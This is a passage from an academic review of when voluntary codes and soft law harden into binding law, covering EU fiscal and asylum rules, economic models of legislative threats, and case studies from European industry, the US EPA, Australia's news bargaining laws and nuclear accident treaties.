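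The clearest contrast is the EU's Stability and Growth Pact of 1997, which limits government deficits to 3 per cent of national income and debt to 60 per cent. France and Germany ran excessive deficits in 2002–03, but the EU's finance ministers failed to sanction them. Governments relaxed the Pact in 2005, then tightened it after the debt crisis began in 2009. Sanctions had needed a qualified majority of governments in favour. Under the new procedure, a sanction recommended by the European Commission, the EU's executive, goes ahead unless a qualified majority votes against it.

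Poor implementation cannot explain the difference, because compliance was weak in both periods. The 2005 reform is more consistent with loss avoidance, since the parties relaxed a rule whose penalties had failed to deter France and Germany, two of the most powerful members. But both countries also had an obvious interest in escaping sanctions, whether or not a softer Pact was better for the EU as a whole.

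Migration is a difficult case for any theory that crises produce hard law. Asylum applications in the EU doubled from about 663,000 in 2014 to 1.3 million in 2015, and a Commission report found that 17 member states had broken the EU's main asylum regulation at least once. The Commission proposed a binding scheme for distributing asylum seekers among member states, under which a government would pay €250,000 for each person it refused to take. The European Parliament wanted to go further, but several Central European governments strongly opposed compulsory distribution, and the scheme failed to win enough support. The EU relied instead on recommendations, a political agreement with Turkey and, in 2018, a deal on solidarity that was possible only because it was not binding.

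Saurugger and Terpan conclude that even all four factors together do not guarantee hardening, because it also needs a broad consensus among member states. This is plausible but not very informative, since legislation that needs many governments' votes will rarely pass without broad consensus. The study also covers only a few episodes, and Saurugger and Terpan already knew the outcomes when they scored the crises. Its great strength is that it includes crises that did not produce hard law.

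### Is soft law a first stage of law?

A common view is that soft law comes first and hard law follows. Gruchalla-Wesierski thought that soft law promotes a trend towards hardening simply by existing. Shaffer and Pollack find a similar view among lawyers who treat hard law as the ideal and soft law as a stepping stone or second-best substitute.

Scholars who study persuasion offer the best theoretical support for this picture. They argue that reporting and peer review under a soft rule can build trust and shared ideas, until governments accept a binding version they would once have refused. On this view, experience with soft law makes hardening more likely, though the scholars do not claim that it must happen.

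Theories in which states weigh the advantages and disadvantages of soft law predict hardening only if that balance changes. Abbott and Snidal describe a path from non-binding instruments to binding commitments, but they hold that soft law is often preferable in its own right. A rule can stay soft indefinitely if the drawbacks of hard law that led states to choose soft law persist. Under Guzman and Meyer's delegation theory, states have good reason to keep a rule soft for as long as it may need revising. Shaffer and Pollack expect soft law to lead to hard law where powerful states agree, but where they disagree, states may use it to resist hard law.

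The EU's experience fits these conditional theories better than it fits a simple sequence from soft law to hard law. Its asylum policy relied mainly on binding rules for years before governments turned to recommendations, and its budget rules softened before they hardened.

Researchers could test the two approaches by comparing codes of different ages. If experience with soft law matters in itself, a ten-year-old code should be more likely to harden than a new one under similar conditions. If only costs and benefits matter, age should make little difference once researchers account for changes in them. The comparison would need care because codes that harden easily do so early, leaving the most resistant ones among the oldest codes that are still soft law.

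## How a threat of legislation holds a voluntary code together

Firms may keep a legally unenforceable promise because they expect legislation if they break it. Political scientists call this background threat the shadow of hierarchy, where "hierarchy" means a government's power to impose a decision on people who have not agreed to it. Börzel (2010), in *Governance with/out Government*, traces the idea to the social scientists Renate Mayntz and Fritz Scharpf. Scharpf (1994), in *Games Real Actors Could Play*, argued that negotiations embedded in a hierarchy or a network of cooperative relationships can achieve more coordination than bargaining alone. For example, a trade association and a ministry will bargain differently if both know the ministry can bring a bill to parliament.

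### What makes a threat credible

In the usual case, legislators threaten to pass an unwelcome law unless firms change their behaviour. Héritier and Lehmkuhl (2008) say in *The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance* that the firms' response depends on how likely the law is and what form it would take. They also find that divided governments make weaker threats. For instance, the threat to the industries concerned became less credible when one department of the European Commission wanted environmental legislation and another preferred self-regulation.

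Officials can threaten a firm without doing so explicitly. In *Ruling by bullying*, Álvarez Ugarte (2026) counts as a threat any statement or action by which officials with regulatory power convey that they want a firm to change its conduct. These threats range from private remarks to public hearings and formal inquiries. Formal steps towards regulation suggest a stronger commitment, so they probably have more effect on firms. They are also easier to study, because a private warning may leave no public record even if it works.

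Börzel describes a dilemma for weak governments. A government that cannot pass and enforce laws most needs firms to act voluntarily, but firms have little reason to fear its threats. Such governments may also avoid working with companies for fear that the companies will capture them.

### How the chance of a law affects the target

Economists have modelled the shadow of hierarchy, mostly in studies of pollution. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) starts with a regulator and one firm. The firm accepts a voluntary target if meeting it costs no more than the expected cost of legislation, which is the cost of complying with the law multiplied by the probability that it passes.

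Suppose that cutting pollution by B units costs the firm B²/2 and gives the public a benefit of B. The net benefit, B − B²/2, is greatest at B = 1. Suppose also that the threatened law would require this cut, which would cost the firm 0.5. If the law has a 36 per cent chance of passing, its expected cost to the firm is 0.18, so the firm will accept any voluntary target up to 0.6, which would also cost it 0.18. If the chance is 64 per cent, the expected cost is 0.32 and the limit rises to 0.8.

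If the law has a 36 per cent chance of passing, the lowest target the regulator would accept is 0.2, because a certain cut of that size gives the same expected net benefit, 0.18, as waiting for the legislature. Any target between 0.2 and 0.6 therefore leaves both sides at least as well off as waiting would. If the chance is 64 per cent, the range is 0.4 to 0.8. Where they settle within the range depends on their bargaining power.

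Segerson and Miceli show that a mutually beneficial agreement always exists when there is only one firm. A higher probability of legislation generally raises the agreement's target, and a high enough probability can raise it to the level with the greatest net benefit, though this is not guaranteed.

Some models take the probability of legislation as given, but in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010), the regulator can raise it by gathering evidence and making the case to legislators. This gives the firm a reason to cut some pollution early, because a law would then achieve less and the regulator would put less effort into getting one.

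In the example above, suppose that securing a probability p of a law requires p²/2 of effort from the regulator. If the firm has done nothing, the regulator will aim for a 50 per cent chance of a law, and the firm will then accept a target of up to 0.71. If the firm first cuts 0.2 by itself, the regulator will aim for only 32 per cent and the firm will accept at most 0.59, so a small voluntary cut leads to a weaker code. Fleckinger and Glachant conclude that early self-regulation reduces public welfare when the regulator goes on to negotiate a code, but improves it when the regulator can only legislate. This result depends on the regulator being able to affect the chance of a law. If the regulator can change only how strict the law is, early self-regulation does not affect welfare.

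### When the firm can break its promise

A firm that accepts a target may still fail to meet it. *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement* (Glachant, 2004) studies this problem using three players: a regulator who wants to maximise public welfare, a polluting firm and a legislature open to lobbying. The regulator and the firm can agree on a voluntary target. If they fail to agree, or if the firm breaks the agreement, the regulator asks the legislature for a law. The legislature always passes one, but the firm can pay to weaken it.

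The legislated target is L, and the firm's lobbying cost is x. To find them, Glachant assumes that the legislator who decides the matter cares about both public welfare and campaign contributions. Let λ be the weight on welfare, which leaves 1 − λ for contributions. With no contributions, the legislator would choose the best target for the public, which is 1 in the example. The firm can get a lower target only by paying enough to make up for the lost welfare:

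x = λ/(1 − λ) × (welfare at the best target − welfare at L)

The firm then chooses the L that minimises its total cost, C(L) + x, where C is the cost of cutting pollution. At that L, one more unit of pollution control would cost the firm λ.

With C(B) = B²/2, a benefit of B and λ = 0.6, the legislated target is 0.6. Complying with it costs the firm 0.6²/2 = 0.18. Public welfare is 0.42, which is 0.08 below the 0.50 at the best target, so lobbying costs the firm 0.6/0.4 × 0.08 = 0.12. The law therefore costs the firm 0.30 in all, compared with 0.50 for complying with an unweakened law.

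If the firm were certain to keep its word, it would accept a voluntary target of up to 0.77, which also costs 0.30. It would accept more than the law requires because a code saves it the cost of lobbying. The regulator would gain as well, because any target between 0.60 and 0.77 is better for the public than the weakened law. Glachant proves that such a bargain always exists if compliance is certain.

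If the firm breaks a voluntary code, however, the regulator can only start the process that leads to the law, and the firm bears the cost later. Glachant uses δ, a number between 0 and 1, for the weight that the firm gives to this future cost. The firm complies only if

C(B) ≤ δ[C(L) + x(L)]

The left side is the cost of keeping the promise, and the right side is the cost of breaking it, as the firm sees it today. The law would require a target of 0.6. For a patient firm with δ = 0.9, the right side is 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.27, so the firm will keep any target up to about 0.73, which is stricter than the law. For an impatient firm with δ = 0.5, the right side is 0.15 and the limit is about 0.55, which is weaker than the law. At δ = 0.6, the limit equals the law's target.

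The match with λ, which is also 0.6, follows from the cost function. The strictest target the firm will keep is √(δλ) and the legislated target is λ, so the best available code is stricter than the law whenever δ is greater than λ. The better the legislature resists lobbying, the more patient the firm must be for a code to be stricter than the law. *Non-Binding Voluntary Agreements* (Glachant, 2007), the published version of the model, similarly concludes that non-binding agreements can improve on legislation when lobbying is very effective and neither the firm nor the regulator discounts the future heavily.

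A code has the greatest advantage over legislation when lobbying has weakened the law but the firm still wants to avoid it. With δ = 0.9, the best code is worth 0.045 more to the public than the law when λ is 0.6. That advantage grows to about 0.16 as λ falls to 0.13. It then shrinks towards zero as λ falls further, because the law becomes too weak to be worth avoiding, and a legislature that lobbyists control completely would pose no threat.

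These results favour codes partly because the regulator in the model serves only the public interest. Fleckinger and Glachant acknowledge that an agreement improves welfare in their model because a benevolent regulator negotiates it. If the regulator is closer to industry than the legislature is, it could agree to a code that is worse for the public than the law.

### Signing in order to delay a law

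A firm decides separately whether to sign a code and whether to comply with it. Suppose the regulator proposes a target of 0.7, which would cost the firm 0.245. The firm has three options, and the table shows the cost of each as the firm values it today.

| Firm's choice | Patient firm (δ = 0.9) | Impatient firm (δ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to sign and face the law now | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Sign and comply | 0.245 | 0.245 |
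| Sign, break the code and face the law later | 0.27 | 0.15 |

Both firms sign, but only the patient one complies. The impatient firm signs to postpone the law. Refusing to sign is never the best choice in this model, whatever the target, because a firm can always delay the cost by signing and then breaking the code. A signature is therefore no evidence that a firm intends to comply, and a long list of signatories is poor evidence that a code works.

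The value of δ depends on how quickly government acts as well as how heavily the firm discounts future costs. If a firm discounts those costs by a tenth each year and a law would take one year to arrive, δ is 0.9. If the law would take six years, because regulators are slow to detect a breach and the legislature is slow to act, δ falls to about 0.53, and the same firm would sign the code and break it. A government could therefore strengthen a code without changing its text, by checking compliance early or keeping a bill ready.

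Glachant assumes that the regulator always carries out the threat after a breach, which is questionable. If the patient firm broke its promise, the regulator could ask for the law, worth 0.42 to the public, or negotiate a new code at 0.73, worth about 0.46. The new code looks better at the time. But a firm that expects a second chance has less reason to keep its first promise, so the regulator may need a reputation for carrying out its threats.

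### Free riding among firms

If a threat applies to a whole industry, each firm would like the others to do the work of avoiding the law. Segerson and Miceli find that this can make an agreement less likely. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) shows that a code can still survive when only some firms take part.

Their simplest example has two identical firms. Each earns a profit of $100 minus (10 − e)², where e is its emissions, so each emits 10 units if left alone. The regulator wants to reduce total emissions from 20 units to 16. If the firms do not achieve this voluntarily, the regulator will impose a tax of $4 per unit. Each firm would then emit 8 units and have a profit of $64 after tax. Firms that join the code share the required cut equally, and a firm that stays out still emits 10 units. The table gives each firm's profit in dollars, with Firm 1 first.

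| | Firm 2 joins | Firm 2 stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 joins | 96, 96 | 84, 100 |
| Firm 1 stays out | 100, 84 | 64, 64 |

If Firm 2 joins, Firm 1 does better by staying out and earning $100 instead of $96. If Firm 2 stays out, Firm 1 does better by joining and earning $84, because otherwise both would pay the tax. In the stable outcome, one firm joins and the other free rides. The industry still meets the target, so low participation does not prove that a code has failed. But the cut costs more when one firm makes all of it. The two firms earn a total of $184, compared with $192 before tax if they shared the cut.

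A stricter target makes the code more fragile. If the regulator wants total emissions of 12 units, a firm that joins alone earns $36, the same as it would under the higher tax needed to reach that target. It gains nothing by joining alone, so the code may fail. At 10 units, by the same arithmetic, a firm that joins alone would earn nothing, compared with $25 under the tax, so neither firm joins and the regulator imposes the tax, even though each would earn $75 if both joined.

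Whether participating firms would welcome a law depends on the kind of law. With a target of 16 units, the lone participant earns 84 under the code and 64 under the tax, so it would oppose the tax. It would welcome a law that limited each firm to 8 units, since it would then earn 96 and only the free rider would lose.

*Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat* models a similar problem in financial markets, where firms disclose information to avoid regulation. It finds that in many cases the firms can prevent regulation only if some disclose more than others. The disclosures are also mostly just enough to prevent regulation, much as a firm in the pollution models has no reason to exceed its target.

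### When the threat becomes a law

In Glachant's model, a code never becomes law if everyone knows δ and λ and the firm believes the threat, because the regulator can see in advance which promises the firm would break. If the best code is better than the law, the regulator proposes a target that the firm will meet, and the code holds. If the law is better, the regulator goes straight to the legislature. A code can become law only if something else is involved, such as a shock to the firm, a change in the threat or information that one side lacks.

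Suppose δ is 0.7, λ is 0.6, and the firm has signed a code with a target of 0.65, the strictest it will keep. The table shows what happens if one of these numbers then changes.

| Change after signing | Law would require | Strictest code the firm would keep | Better for the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.65 | Existing code |
| Legislature resists lobbying more (λ = 0.8) | 0.80 | 0.75 | Law |
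| Legislature resists lobbying less (λ = 0.3) | 0.30 | 0.46 | Weaker code |
| Firm becomes less patient (δ = 0.5) | 0.60 | 0.55 | Law |

Only the impatient firm in the last row breaks its promise, which leads to a law that the regulator prefers to any code. A firm might become impatient if, for example, it ran short of cash and cared more about this year's costs. In the second row, the firm has complied fully, but the regulator now wants a law because the legislature would pass a much better one than before. In the third row, the threat has become too weak to hold the firm to 0.65. The regulator could still ask for a law, but that law would require less than half as much as the original code. A weaker code would be better for the public, so the likely result is softening.

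A threat of legislation that was already strong when firms signed the code helps to hold it together, but a threat that grows afterwards may lead the government to replace the code with a law. Researchers who want to explain hardening should therefore measure how the threat has changed since the code began, as well as its current strength.

### When the regulator cannot tell how patient a firm is

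In the fuller version of his model, Glachant assumes that only the firm knows δ. The regulator knows its range and treats every value in it as equally likely. A stricter target brings a larger benefit if the firm complies but makes a breach more likely, so the regulator has to balance the two.

If a legislature is very open to lobbying, with λ = 0.1, the law would require a cut of only 0.10, worth 0.095 to the public. Suppose the firm's patience, δ, could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. Even the least patient firm would keep a voluntary target of 0.10, but that target is no better than the law. The regulator does best with a target of about 0.17, which a firm will break if its δ is below about 0.28. The chance of a breach is 23 per cent. Allowing for that risk, the code is still worth about 0.119, more than the law.

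In this example, a statute replaces the code about 23 per cent of the time, even though nothing has changed since the firm signed. The regulator knew the risk and judged it worth taking. A code's failure therefore does not show that agreeing to it was a mistake or that an outside event caused it to fail.

Hidden information can also prevent a code from appearing. If λ is 0.6 and δ could be anything from 0.5 to 0.9, the safe target is 0.55, which is worth about 0.40 to the public, while the law is worth 0.42. Stricter targets are worth even less once the regulator allows for the risk of a breach. The regulator therefore chooses the law, although a firm with δ = 0.9 would have kept a stricter code. That firm cannot prove its patience by promising to comply, because an impatient firm would make the same promise. Across the cases he considers, Glachant finds that codes are more likely where the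 legislature is more responsive to lobbying and the compliance problem is less severe.

His formula probably understates how often regulators would risk trying a code. It assigns no public value to a broken code, although the law that follows has some value. If the formula included that value, a breach would be a smaller loss to the regulator, who would then have more reason to try strict codes. There would be more codes, and more of them would end in legislation.

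### Codes with no threat behind them

All these models assume the government could legislate if the code failed. But Lyon and Maxwell (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, point out that regulators often turn to voluntary programmes because they cannot get a law passed. In the United States, for instance, the government promoted voluntary climate programmes after its proposed energy tax failed in 1993.

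Their model reverses Glachant's order of events. Firms first decide whether to adopt cleaner technology unilaterally. The regulator then proposes a pollution tax, which is less likely to pass the more it would cost the industry. If the tax fails, the regulator offers firms a subsidy to adopt the technology voluntarily. In real programmes, the subsidy may be technical help or good publicity.

A firm that leaves such a programme loses the help but does not make a law more likely, because the legislature has already refused to act. Breaches are therefore unlikely to turn the programme into law unless they also weaken the opposition that defeated the tax. A code that began as a substitute for a failed bill may look the same on paper as one that firms signed to avoid a law. To tell them apart, researchers need to know whether a bill had a realistic chance of passing when the firms signed.

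## What case studies show about legislative threats

Researchers can often find out whether a bill had a realistic chance of passing. Draft laws and consultation papers leave a dated record, and negotiators can say in interviews what they feared at the time. Political scientists have used such evidence to test the theory of the shadow of hierarchy in various industries, with mixed results.

### Plastic and paper in Europe

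Héritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, compared the paper and PVC plastic industries in the EU, Germany and Britain. They studied six cases and held 46 interviews. Their two main hypotheses were that an industry regulates itself when a government starts to introduce or tighten a law, and that self-regulation works better when the government has stronger means of controlling it.

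The evidence largely supports the first hypothesis, since a threat of legislation came before the code in every case except British PVC. At EU level, the PVC industry promised to recycle 200,000 tonnes of waste a year by 2010. The paper industry promised a recycling rate of 56 per cent by 2005, and later 66 per cent by 2010.

The paper industry's targets are harder to explain because they were demanding even though the threat of legislation was weak. In the economic models, a weak threat supports only a weak target. If the industry had been motivated mainly by fear of legislation, it would probably have promised less and had little reason to raise the target later.

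The threat of legislation also faded in both industries once they had signed codes that pre-empted it. Héritier and Eckert found that firms then carried out the codes under only a weak shadow of hierarchy. A signed code gives officials a reason to move on to other problems. To revive the threat, they would have to show that the code was failing and then restart the legislative process. A distant deadline makes failure harder to show unless the code also sets interim targets, because nobody can prove in 2003 that an industry has missed a target for 2010. Firms have less reason to comply when the response to failure is slower and less certain.

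Both industries therefore worked under weak control, but they did not perform equally well. Héritier and Eckert attribute the difference to market incentives. Paper mills can use waste paper in place of fresh pulp, so much of the recycling the industry promised could pay for itself. Old PVC is less attractive because it often leaves a building decades after installation, mixed with other materials, and the recycled product has to compete with cheap new plastic.

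The paper industry's higher target is thus poor evidence that the code changed much, because firms may promise a lot when they expect to do most of it anyway. Measuring the effect of the threat would require knowing how much paper the mills would have recycled without it, and market prices affect that figure every year.

The study's design also limits its evidence on how codes arise. All six cases ended in some form of self-regulation, so they cannot show how often a threat fails to produce any. The cases are not fully independent either, since a German manufacturer may sign a German code because it fears an EU directive.

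### The threat that broke up an agreement

*Political Contestation in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (Meyer 2012) describes a threat that had the opposite effect. The standard international container fits European pallets badly, so European road, rail and water carriers had long used their own incompatible containers, which each had developed separately. As a result, workers often had to unload and reload goods at a border or when moving them from lorry to train.

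In the mid-1990s, companies that combine road and rail transport began designing a common container in a committee of CEN, the European standards organisation. They reached a preliminary agreement in May 1997. The new container would hold up to 33 pallets, while a comparable international one held 25. It could be lifted from the top by crane and stacked on ships.

In 2003 the European Commission tried to speed things up by proposing to recognise the design as an official European standard. Firms could still use other containers, but the Commission implied that it might later introduce laws to reward those who adopted the standard or penalise those who did not. It refused to say which, and rumours spread of tax incentives, subsidies reserved for compliant firms and an eventual ban on other containers. The industry took the threat seriously because the Commission's transport department had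 a reputation for imposing legislation.

The agreement then collapsed. Road hauliers and coastal shipping companies that had stayed out of the committee joined it, and CEN never called a vote because the design no longer had enough support. Barge owners, who said they lacked the money and expertise for committee work, lobbied politicians instead. They argued that many barges could carry only three of the wider containers side by side rather than four, a loss of 25 per cent.

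The proposal also failed in the EU's institutions. The Council, which represents national governments, dropped it from the agenda after one round of discussions. The European Parliament supported it but voted for a narrower container, which would fit into ocean-going ships but not hold the pallets it was meant for. The Commission restored the original width in 2004. Its transport department then turned against the idea, and the Commission withdrew the proposal in March 2008. The Commission had also decided to permit a rival, the 45-foot container, which left the proposed standard uncompetitive.

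Meyer's explanation starts with what firms want. A company may welcome a law that forces competitors to adopt its preferred design, whereas theories of the shadow of hierarchy usually assume that firms would rather avoid legislation. The road and rail companies had reason to want their container made compulsory, and the barge owners to fear it.

Firms with such different interests can usually agree on a standard only if few of them take part. Before 2003 the committee was small and like-minded, because membership was expensive and outsiders could ignore a standard that nobody had to use. Once legislation was threatened, firms could no longer count on ignoring the standard, and more of them joined. The newcomers wanted different designs, and those with little to gain from a common standard could block one at little loss to themselves.

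Carrying out the threat would also have required legislation, so opponents could try to stop it in the Parliament or the Council, either of which could veto it. Lobbying them took less money and technical knowledge than committee work. Political debate also drew attention to who would lose from the standard rather than its savings for the industry as a whole. Once the road and rail companies could no longer control the design, they stopped putting effort into it.

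The sequence of events fits this account well, and Meyer supports it with 18 interviews. It is less certain that the process would have succeeded without the Commission. Six years after the preliminary agreement, the committee had still not turned it into a finished standard. The firms that objected in 2003 might have objected to any container that looked likely to dominate the market.

The kind of threat also matters. In the usual theory, a government threatens a law that the signatories like less than their code, so they all have an interest in making the code work. The Commission instead hinted that it would make the code itself compulsory. A threat like that gives the code's supporters no such interest, since they would gain if the government carried it out, and it gives opponents a strong reason to undermine the code. Meyer's argument is therefore most convincing where firms compete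 over whose rule will prevail, as they often do over technical standards. It applies less well to an industry whose members all dislike the proposed law for the same reasons.

### Inspections as a threat

A government can also pressure firms by enforcing existing laws. *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law* (Innes and Sam, 2008) looks for this pressure in the 33/50 programme, which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched in 1991. The EPA asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. It invited 10,167 firms over the life of the programme, and 1,294 joined. Participants had to file a plan, but nobody could enforce the targets.

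Officially, joining had no effect on how regulators treated a company. Innes and Sam suspected an unspoken bargain in which participants cut pollution and regulators left them alone. If so, the firms that regulators had scrutinized most should have been the most eager to join, and should have faced less scrutiny afterwards.

They tested the first prediction on 325 manufacturing firms, about half of which had joined. For the second, they followed 1,257 facilities from 1989 to 1995. The table gives the share of facilities that had at least one inspection, or at least one enforcement action, under the Clean Air Act (the main US air pollution law) in an average year.

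| | Participants, 1989–91 | Participants, 1992–95 | Non-participants, 1989–91 | Non-participants, 1992–95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | 32.3% | 30.2% | 25.4% | 28.2% |
| Enforcement action | 5.2% | 7.5% | 6.1% | 10.6% |

Regulators took more enforcement action against both groups in the later period, but the increase was smaller for participants. These raw figures do not account for differences between the firms, such as participants' much larger average size. After adjusting for size, location, past violations and other factors, Innes and Sam estimated that by 1995 participation had reduced inspections by 26 or 37 per cent, depending on the statistical model, and the likelihood of enforcement action by 44 per cent.

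The first prediction also held. Firms that had faced enforcement action in 1989–90 were about 12 percentage points more likely to join than similar firms that had not.

Estimating the effect on pollution was harder, because firms that were going to cut their releases anyway might have been more willing to join. Innes and Sam therefore modelled each firm's decision to join and used the result to correct for this. They estimated that the programme cut participants' releases by more than 45 per cent of their average 1990 level, with most of the reduction in the first year. One earlier study put the reduction below 19 per cent, and another found none after allowing for changes over time that affected all firms. The direction of the effect on inspections and enforcement is therefore easier to accept than the size of the effect on pollution.

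Innes and Sam measured the threat of new legislation only indirectly, using membership of the Sierra Club, a large environmental group, as a sign of how easily campaigners in a state could win tighter rules. Firms in states with more members were more likely to join once the model controlled for other differences, although the effect weakened as membership rose. In the unadjusted data, however, participants' home states had slightly fewer members per head. Membership may also reflect general public concern about pollution, which could influence a company even if no legislator was considering a bill.

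The results still matter for classifying voluntary codes, because a code with no bill behind it may depend on a different threat, such as more frequent inspections. That threat is easier to carry out than a threat to legislate, because regulators can use it against one firm at a time and without asking a legislature. It also reduces their need for a new law.

### Australia's news bargaining law

Australia went further than most governments by writing its threat into a statute. The News Media and Digital Platforms Mandatory Bargaining Code, which took effect in March 2021, was meant to make large online platforms pay news publishers. Despite its name, the code would bind only platforms that the government designated. A designated platform would have to negotiate in good faith with registered news businesses. If the talks failed, an arbitrator would choose between the two sides' final offers.

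The government relied on the threat of designation and did not designate anyone in the code's first year, but platforms still made deals. The Australian Treasury's *News Media and Digital Platforms Mandatory Bargaining Code* (2022), a review of that year, counted 23 agreements by Google and 13 by Meta, the owner of Facebook, and judged them highly unlikely to have happened without the code. Nine Entertainment, one of the largest publishers, also doubted that it would have seen many deals, if any, without the code. Publishers had an interest in praising a law that earned them money, but the timing supports their view, because some platforms signed deals in anticipation of the law before it took effect.

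Outsiders could not judge the deals properly because the contracts were confidential, and even the Australian Treasury did not see them. Rod Sims, a former head of the competition regulator, estimated their total value at more than A$200 million. Some publishers told the Treasury that they had gained little. Google reached agreements with the public broadcaster SBS and the news site The Conversation, but Meta refused to negotiate with either and appeared to stop making new deals in the second half of 2021. The radio industry's trade body said that 95 per cent of commercial radio networks had failed to get a deal with Meta, and 90 per cent had failed to get one with Google.

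The economic models would predict this patchy coverage. The government could designate a platform but could not order it to pay a particular publisher, so a platform only had to make enough deals to keep the minister from designating it.

Meta's agreements lasted three years, and in March 2024 it announced that it would not renew them. The government could then have carried out its threat to designate Meta under the 2021 law. But a platform could escape its obligations under that law by removing news from its service, as the Prime Minister of Australia's *Consultation on the News Bargaining Incentive now open* acknowledges. Facebook had already shown that it was willing to do this when it blocked news in Australia for several days in February 2021, while Parliament was considering the bill. Designation might therefore have left publishers with no money from Meta and fewer readers.

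In December 2024 the government announced a different approach, the News Bargaining Incentive. Gray (2026) reported in *The News Bargaining Incentive is put on ice* in June 2026 that the government had postponed the bill until after Parliament's winter break, and that the White House had called the draft "foreign extortion". Parliament passed the bill that August, twenty months after the announcement.

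The new law charges large search and social media platforms 2.5 per cent of their Australian digital advertising revenue, whether or not they carry news. Platforms can reduce the charge by making deals with at least eight news businesses (Stan 2026, *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law*). Deals with large publishers count for 150 per cent of their value and deals with smaller ones for 200 per cent. No single deal can offset more than a quarter of what the platform owes.

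A platform that earns A$1 billion from such advertising would owe A$25 million if it made no deals. It could cancel the charge by paying about A$16.7 million to large publishers, or A$12.5 million to small ones, as long as it spread the money widely enough. Paying publishers directly is therefore cheaper than paying the government. If a platform pays the charge, a separate statute, the News Journalism Payments Act 2026, determines how the money reaches news businesses (University of Technology Sydney, 2026).

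The deals are still voluntary, but the law behind them is harder. Under the 2021 law, a platform had no duty to bargain until a minister designated it. Now the charge applies automatically to any search or social media platform with revenue above A$250 million, and the statute sets the exact amount. According to the Australian Taxation Office's guidance, *News bargaining incentive*, the law commenced on 27 August 2026 and applies from the 2025–26 financial year. The charge therefore covers a period before the law was passed, which reduces what platforms could gain from the delay.

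In Australia, a weaker threat led to a harder law, whereas in Glachant's model one tends to soften a code. The threat weakens in the model because the legislature becomes more open to lobbying. Australia's threat was weak because the statute had a gap, which Parliament was still able and willing to close.

### Starting a code and replacing it

Threats of legislation explain well why many codes and voluntary deals begin. The Australian platforms signed as the law approached, and five of the six European codes on plastic and paper followed a threat. But British PVC producers acted without one, and the freight companies failed to agree despite one. A threat therefore makes a code more likely, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. How much more likely is unknown, because researchers have rarely counted the threats that didn't lead to a code or deal.

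Threats are a much poorer explanation for why law later replaces a code. If a government makes its strongest threats just before firms sign, and signing takes the subject off the agenda, the threat will usually be weaker from then on. In Australia, the strength of the threat would have predicted new legislation in 2021, when platforms most feared designation, and not after 2024, when Meta had shown that it could walk away.

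The threat had existed for three years without producing a designation or a new bill. Then, in 2024, Meta publicly stopped paying, and ministers could no longer point to the deals as a reason to leave the law alone. Explaining the timing of a law therefore means finding out what reopened the question after the code seemed to settle it, and whether the legislature could then act.

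## Disasters and scandals

A disaster can lead legislators to reconsider a question that a voluntary code seemed to have settled, because it makes inaction harder to defend. John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of the US federal government, describes policymaking as three largely independent streams: problems, which compete for officials' attention; proposals, which specialists develop, often years before there is demand for them; and politics, which changes with elections, the public mood and the strength of organised interests. A policy window is a short period when the streams come together and a proposal that would normally fail can become law.

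Some policy windows are predictable, such as the expiry of a statute. Others open with what Thomas Birkland, in *After Disaster* (1997), called a focusing event, a sudden and fairly rare event that harms a particular area or group, or suggests that worse harm is possible. The public and policymakers learn of it at almost the same time, so industry has little chance to prepare a response. Even then, somebody has to press for change. Birkland found that earthquakes prompted more discussion of new policy in Congress than hurricanes did, partly because seismologists and engineers had organised to demand it and no comparable group lobbied about hurricanes.

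After a disaster, a voluntary code can serve as a ready-made proposal for a law. Legislators in a hurry can copy its definitions, and firms that have promised to follow its rules will find it hard to call those rules unworkable. Critics may also blame the code for the disaster, and what they then demand depends on who caused the harm. If the firm responsible never signed the code, the obvious remedy is to make it compulsory. If a signatory broke its promise, critics will want inspections and penalties. If a signatory complied fully, they will want stricter rules.

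### Nuclear accidents: a treaty in five months

In 1982 experts convened by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) warned that a nuclear accident near a border could harm a neighbouring country with little capacity to respond. The agency responded with two sets of voluntary guidelines, the *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements* (1984) and the *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985). Experts from 19 member states, including the Soviet Union, worked on the second set. They suggested that neighbouring states agree to tell each other about any actual or potential release that might cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance". They also listed what to report, such as the nature and time of the accident, the characteristics of the release and the weather.

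A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not announce the accident until two days later, after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. The delay broke no duty under the guidelines, which only advised states to make arrangements with their neighbours.

Government experts drafted a treaty in four weeks that summer. The IAEA's General Conference adopted the *Convention on early notification of a nuclear accident* (1986) on 26 September, five months after the explosion. The same day, it adopted a companion treaty on emergency assistance, which the 1984 guidelines had covered. The notification convention came into force on 27 October and has 136 parties, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency's summary.

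The notification treaty kept the guidelines' test of "radiological safety significance" and much of their list of information to report. Of the three elements of legalization, it mainly added obligation, since a state must now notify others of such an accident. It did not add precision, because neither text defines the key phrase and only the guidelines linked notification to the emergency categories in each plant's plan. The treaty also delegates little, since the IAEA passes on information but cannot punish a state that fails to notify.

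An existing text helps explain the speed, but the subject was also easy to agree on. Any state might be downwind of the next accident, and having to report accidents takes away little of a state's control over its own reactors. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had himself proposed an international warning system in May, so the government with the most reason to be embarrassed did not block agreement.

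States took much longer to agree on rules for running reactors safely. They adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety only in 1994, and it relies on general duties and peer review. The severity of the disaster therefore cannot explain why one treaty followed after five months and the other after eight years. After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, Switzerland proposed amending the 1994 treaty to strengthen the safety requirements for nuclear plants. Other governments resisted, and in 2015 the parties settled for a non-binding declaration.

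### Credit ratings: a code that firms largely followed

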